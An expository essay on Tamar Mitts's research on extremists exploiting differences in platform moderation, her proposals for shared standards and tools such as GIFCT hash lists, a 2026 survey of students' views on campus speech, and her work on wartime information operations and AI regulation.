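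Political scientists discussed the book at a 2025 panel of the American Political Science Association (APSA). Political Science Now lists Brendan Nyhan and Joshua Tucker among the speakers. Kirkus called the book "repetitive and arid" but of some interest to policymakers. In 2026 it won the Best Book Award of APSA's Information Technology and Politics section, which is for books published the previous year. APSA lists Margaret Roberts's *Censored*, on internet censorship in China, as the 2019 winner. In *Banned*, Mitts had cited Roberts's finding that Chinese users whose posts were censored became more likely to seek out the forbidden information.

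## Policy proposals, wartime information and generative AI, 2022–2026

If extremist groups exploit differences between platforms' rules, the obvious remedy is to make the rules more alike. Mitts and Jack Snyder offered an early version of this idea in the 2022 *Washington Post* article, where they used the Gab findings to criticize laws that cover only large platforms. One was a Texas statute that let residents sue platforms with more than 50 million US users for removing their posts on ideological grounds. The Supreme Court had temporarily blocked it the month before. Another was a bill in Congress to create a federal commission for digital platforms, which would have had no authority over small ones.

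Mitts and Snyder accepted that bans on large platforms make ordinary users less likely to come across hate speech, and that banned groups lose many of their followers. They worried about the people who move to an unregulated site and become more radical there. This argument works better against the bill than against the Texas law, which would have made large platforms more reluctant to remove posts, so fewer extremists would have had to leave. The law was more likely to increase hate speech on the large platforms, as its opponents said. Mitts and Snyder also wrote a chapter, "Regulating the Marketplace of Ideas", for Snyder's book *Human Rights for Pragmatists* (2022).

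By March 2025, when her book came out, Mitts had a more definite proposal. In her *TIME* essay, she argues that platforms should adopt common standards for a narrow class of content that almost everyone considers harmful, such as explicit calls for violence, and agree on how to enforce them.

Mitts first limits the class to terrorist propaganda and hate speech that advocates violence. Later in the essay she broadens it, adding "hate-based harassment" to the things most Americans would want companies to act on. Harassment is much harder to define than a call for violence, and people who agree that it is wrong often disagree about whether a particular post counts.

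Five days later, Princeton University Press's *Ideas* magazine published her essay *Content Moderation Is a Policy Problem, Not Just a Platform Problem*. In it, Mitts compares moderation to environmental protection and public health, which societies don't leave to individual companies. The comparison suits her theory because a platform that saves money on moderators, somewhat like a factory that saves money on filters, leaves other people to deal with the results.

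### Shared tools for small platforms

Small platforms can't afford hundreds of moderators and lawyers to enforce a common standard, so Mitts recommends tools that many platforms can share. One source is ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), which began at Columbia's Institute of Global Politics and launched in 2025. It offers open-source software and shared databases for finding and removing material that incites violence. Charitable foundations fund it together with technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Roblox. Mitts belongs to the institute and has had a research grant from Google, but mentions neither in the *TIME* essay. Her CV lists no role in ROOST itself.

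She also recommends the databases of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up in 2017. By April 2025 it had nearly three dozen members, including Amazon, Discord and Dropbox, according to Stabile. Its main tool is a shared list of hashes, which are short codes computed from files. When one company finds a terrorist video, it adds the video's hash to the list. Other members check the hashes of new uploads against the list, so they can find copies without sharing the video itself.

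Hashes work well for a video that thousands of people are trying to repost, but they can't help a platform judge a new post or the milder messages that groups write for mainstream audiences. GIFCT also coordinates companies' responses when an attacker livestreams violence or publishes a manifesto. Stabile considers this a marked improvement on the late 2010s, and thinks Mitts may understate it because her research is mostly about text.

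Mitts told Wang that perfect convergence isn't realistic, but that coordination and shared resources can help. She cited the Christchurch Call as an earlier attempt, which aimed to get terrorist content off the internet after the March 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand. She also wants companies to be more transparent and users to get more help understanding the problem.

### Objections to common rules

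A person wrongly banned from one platform can move to another, but if every platform uses the same list, that person may have nowhere to go. The proposal is meant to shut out extremists in the same way, so the risk is hard to remove without making the proposal less effective. Mitts herself warns, in a passage of the book that Stabile quotes, that convergence can "give too much power over online speech to a small number of actors". In the *TIME* essay she adds that governments or companies could abuse such a system, and that people still don't agree on where harmful speech ends and legitimate politics begins.

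Stabile connects her warning to the work of two legal scholars. Danielle Citron has written about "censorship creep", the gradual spread of restrictions to more kinds of speech, and Evelyn Douek about "content cartels", in which a few companies decide together what everyone may post. Both criticize platforms for being too secretive about what they remove.

Governments can cause this kind of creep by changing whom they call terrorists. In February 2025 the United States designated several drug cartels and other criminal organizations as terrorist groups, and Canada then designated many of the same groups. Stabile also reports that senior US officials planned to focus less on white supremacist violence and had threatened to use counterterrorism powers against civil rights activists. Companies rely heavily on government lists in writing their rules, so a change to a list could affect what dozens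 of platforms remove.

Some parts of the narrow class of content in Mitts's proposal are more exposed to this than others. A moderator can usually recognize an explicit call for violence from the post itself, whoever wrote it. But to recognize "terrorist propaganda", the moderator has to know who counts as a terrorist, and governments often decide that. A standard that covered only calls for violence would be less exposed, but it would miss a good deal of recruitment material, including the ISIS videos about public services and comradeship that Mitts found effective.

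The proposal also depends on companies' goodwill. X reportedly left GIFCT's board in late 2024, and Stabile points out that the shared list becomes less useful if large platforms cut their safety teams and contribute fewer hashes. Outsiders would find it hard to detect such a drop, because only YouTube discloses how many hashes it contributes. Platforms might also converge on looser rules, which would close the gaps between them but give extremists their largest audiences back. Mitts's proposal therefore requires convergence on strict rules.

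Laws could require some of what now depends on goodwill. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act covers any site where users can share content or interact, including online games and dating apps, and objects that Mitts treats it much like the European Union's narrower law. The British law could be a good test of the argument Mitts and Snyder made in 2022 because it also covers small sites, though a site like Gab might refuse to comply.

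Olaizola Rosenblat also criticizes Mitts for spending only two paragraphs of the book's conclusion on solutions. In one, Mitts recommends convergence that doesn't restrict lawful speech. Olaizola Rosenblat replies that this runs into the problems Mitts has just described, for instance if anti-democratic governments gain influence over shared databases. In the other, Mitts recommends making moderation more legitimate in users' eyes, which Olaizola Rosenblat calls "aspirational at best".

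That seems a little harsh on the second idea. Olaizola Rosenblat herself mentions appeals processes and public reporting as kinds of regulation the book neglects, and both could make users more willing to accept decisions they dislike. But she is right that the recommendations are thin. In the *TIME* essay, Mitts is clearer about which content she means and which tools could help, but she does not say who would write the common standard or what would happen to a platform that rejected it. The lack of an answer about rejection is more serious, because the platforms most likely to reject the standard are the ones where banned users gather.

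### Where students draw the line on speech

Mitts's proposal assumes that most people agree on at least some speech that goes too far. *Expression at the edge*, a later study by Abramitzky, Grossman, Mitts and two colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in April 2026, gives some idea of how far such agreement extends among American students. The researchers surveyed 3,065 full-time undergraduates between June 6 and July 9, 2024, after a spring of campus protests over the war in Gaza.

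Each student took part in three experiments. In the first, they said whether they would support a campus rule against saying offensive things in public about one randomly chosen group: Black, Jewish, Muslim, transgender or white people. In the second, they read about a professor who had said either that members of one of these groups "play the victim to get special treatment" or that the US would be better without them. They then chose a response, ranging from no action to dismissal. The third was about a student who repeatedly made one of five statements about Jews or Muslims.

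Only 29% supported a rule protecting white people. For the milder remark, 34% wanted the university to suspend or fire the professor, and the harsher remark raised this by 24 percentage points. Whether the professor spoke in class, at a protest or in a private message made no clear difference to the punishment people wanted. The table shows how much support rose when the target was a minority group instead of white people.

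| Target | Suspend or fire the professor | Ban offensive public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +33 points | +38 points |
| Jewish people | +23 points | +33 points |
| Muslim people | +22 points | +36 points |
| Transgender people | +13 points | +30 points |

The students treated Jews and Muslims almost identically, which is notable at a time when the war had divided campuses so sharply.

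The experiment about a student is the most relevant to Mitts's proposal. The mildest statement questioned the group's loyalty to America. About 11% of respondents called it hate speech, and 17% wanted to suspend or expel the speaker. The most extreme statement called the group "the root of all evil" and said people must deal with them "by any means necessary". About 90% called this hate speech, but only about 62% supported suspension or expulsion.

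Nearly all respondents agreed that the most threatening statement was hateful, but they agreed much less about what to do. This is mildly encouraging for Mitts, because deleting a post is a much lighter penalty than expelling a student, and more people would presumably accept it. The results for the middle of the scale are less encouraging. Support for severe punishment was only 5 points higher for a charge that most Jews are Zionists, or most Muslims are jihadists, "who promote an oppressive ideology" than for the mildest statement.

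Abramitzky and colleagues also asked whether speech rules should take the target's identity into account. They call the roughly 64% who said yes particularists, and the rest, who want the same rules for everyone, universalists. Protecting free speech on campus was very important to 74% of particularists and 75% of universalists. A later survey of American adults found a much closer split, 52% to 48%, but similar experimental results.

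Many universalists, the students who believed in equal rules, did not apply them evenly. They were 22 points more likely to support suspending or firing a professor who insulted Black people than one who insulted white people, and 11 points more likely when the target was Jewish. They treated insults to Muslim and transgender people almost the same as insults to white people. Right-wing universalists were less willing to punish insults to Muslims than insults to white people, while left-wing universalists gave minorities extra protection. Students in the political center were more consistent. This suggests that moderators are also likely to apply a common standard for platforms unevenly unless it has precise definitions.

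These comparisons between the two camps were exploratory, unlike the main tests, which the team had preregistered. Some figures from the experiment on campus rules also look wrong. For most of the minority groups, the paper reports an increase of 15–18 points among particularists and 3–13 among universalists, but the overall increase, which should lie between them, is 30–38 points. The overall figures fit the paper's other totals better.

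### Information as a weapon in war

In May 2025 Mitts told Wang that, of her current projects, she would highlight her research on how armed groups use information during wars. These groups may want to look strong, discourage resistance or influence opinion abroad. The audience in her ISIS research mostly lived far from the fighting. People inside a war zone have a more practical reason to pay attention, because supporting the side that is about to lose can be dangerous.

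Her main paper on the subject, written with Asfandyar Mir and Austin Wright, won a prize from the American Political Science Association under the title *Information Operations, Territorial Control, and Perceptions of Power During Conflict*. By July 2025 it had been retitled *The Effectiveness of Wartime Information Operations in the Digital Age* and was still a working paper. The file name of the earlier draft refers to the Taliban, who are also a case study in her book. Mitts had previously worked with Mir and Paul Staniland on a study that used social media to trace rivalries and alliances among Pakistan's elites around the 2018 election.

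The paper won its prize in 2024, according to the American Political Science Association's *Conflict Processes Section Award Recipients*, which lists Aidan Milliff as the 2023 winner. Mitts also gives 2024 in her 2025 CV, but Columbia SIPA and her earlier CV (Mitts 2024) give 2023. The confusion probably arose because the prize goes to a paper from the previous year's annual meeting, a rule described in the Saltzman Institute's *Tamar Mitts Receives APSA's Best Paper Award*.

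In July 2025, Mitts was working on two other projects about the war between Israel and Hamas. One was about how the two sides' information operations work, and the other, with Claire Adida, was about antisemitism and attitudes toward the war.

Her Defense Department grant funds research on similar topics outside wartime. According to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, Columbia's part of the project also examines which policies of platforms and AI companies make influence campaigns harder to run. This extends her interest in platform rules to AI companies.

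### Research and teaching on AI

Mitts has discussed AI most directly as a tool for moderation. Platforms use classifiers to remove material automatically or send it to human reviewers. She told Wang that these classifiers' errors can cause a backlash when users feel a platform has wrongly deleted their posts or suspended them.

Even an accurate classifier can make many of these errors, because most posts are harmless. Suppose that 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 900 posts correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so more than nine in ten flagged posts will have broken no rules. Human reviewers can correct the mistakes, but small platforms have few reviewers. The remaining mistakes give recruiters on platforms with looser rules more aggrieved users to approach.

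She has also studied public opinion on regulating AI. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (2024), Mitts and Raviv first analyzed US media coverage of AI and the signals political and other elites sent about it. They then ran an experiment in a representative survey of Americans. Participants saw messages about racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs, or the social effects of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Mitts and Raviv randomly varied the message and its source, then measured support for regulation.

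Varying the argument separately from the person making it can show which one people respond to. The authors are interested in whether AI regulation is becoming a partisan issue, which is probably the case if the same warning about jobs persuades Democrats only when a Democrat delivers it.

The paper's abstract gives no results, but a Columbia Data Science Institute profile of Shir Raviv, whom Mitts helped mentor there, may describe one of its findings. According to the profile, information from trusted, nonpartisan sources can significantly change people's views of AI, while working under an AI system has little effect on their attitudes to policy. The profile covers several of Raviv's studies and does not link the first finding to the paper with Mitts.

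Two further projects were unfinished in July 2025. One, also with Raviv, is about making people less vulnerable to AI-generated disinformation. "The PIC Framework: Understanding the New Information Environment", with Kylan Rutherford, had been on Mitts's CV since 2024. Neither appears to have been published. Mitts served on SIPA's Generative AI Committee in 2023–24, and her CV lists a fall 2025 course called "Democracy and Democratic Erosion in the AI Era".

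Mitts does not appear to have published a study of how extremists use generative AI, and her interview with Wang covers AI only as a way to find their posts. Her safe-haven argument might extend to AI models, though this is an inference from her theory and not her own view. Companies set different limits on what their models will write, so a group that one chatbot refuses can try another. Extremists put up with moderation on large platforms because they want the audience, but they can use a model with few users and post its output wherever they like. A group would have little reason to use a strict model if a permissive one wrote nearly as well. If the group could download the permissive model, no company could suspend its account. Common rules among most AI companies might therefore achieve less than common rules among most platforms, unless the strict models were much better than the others.
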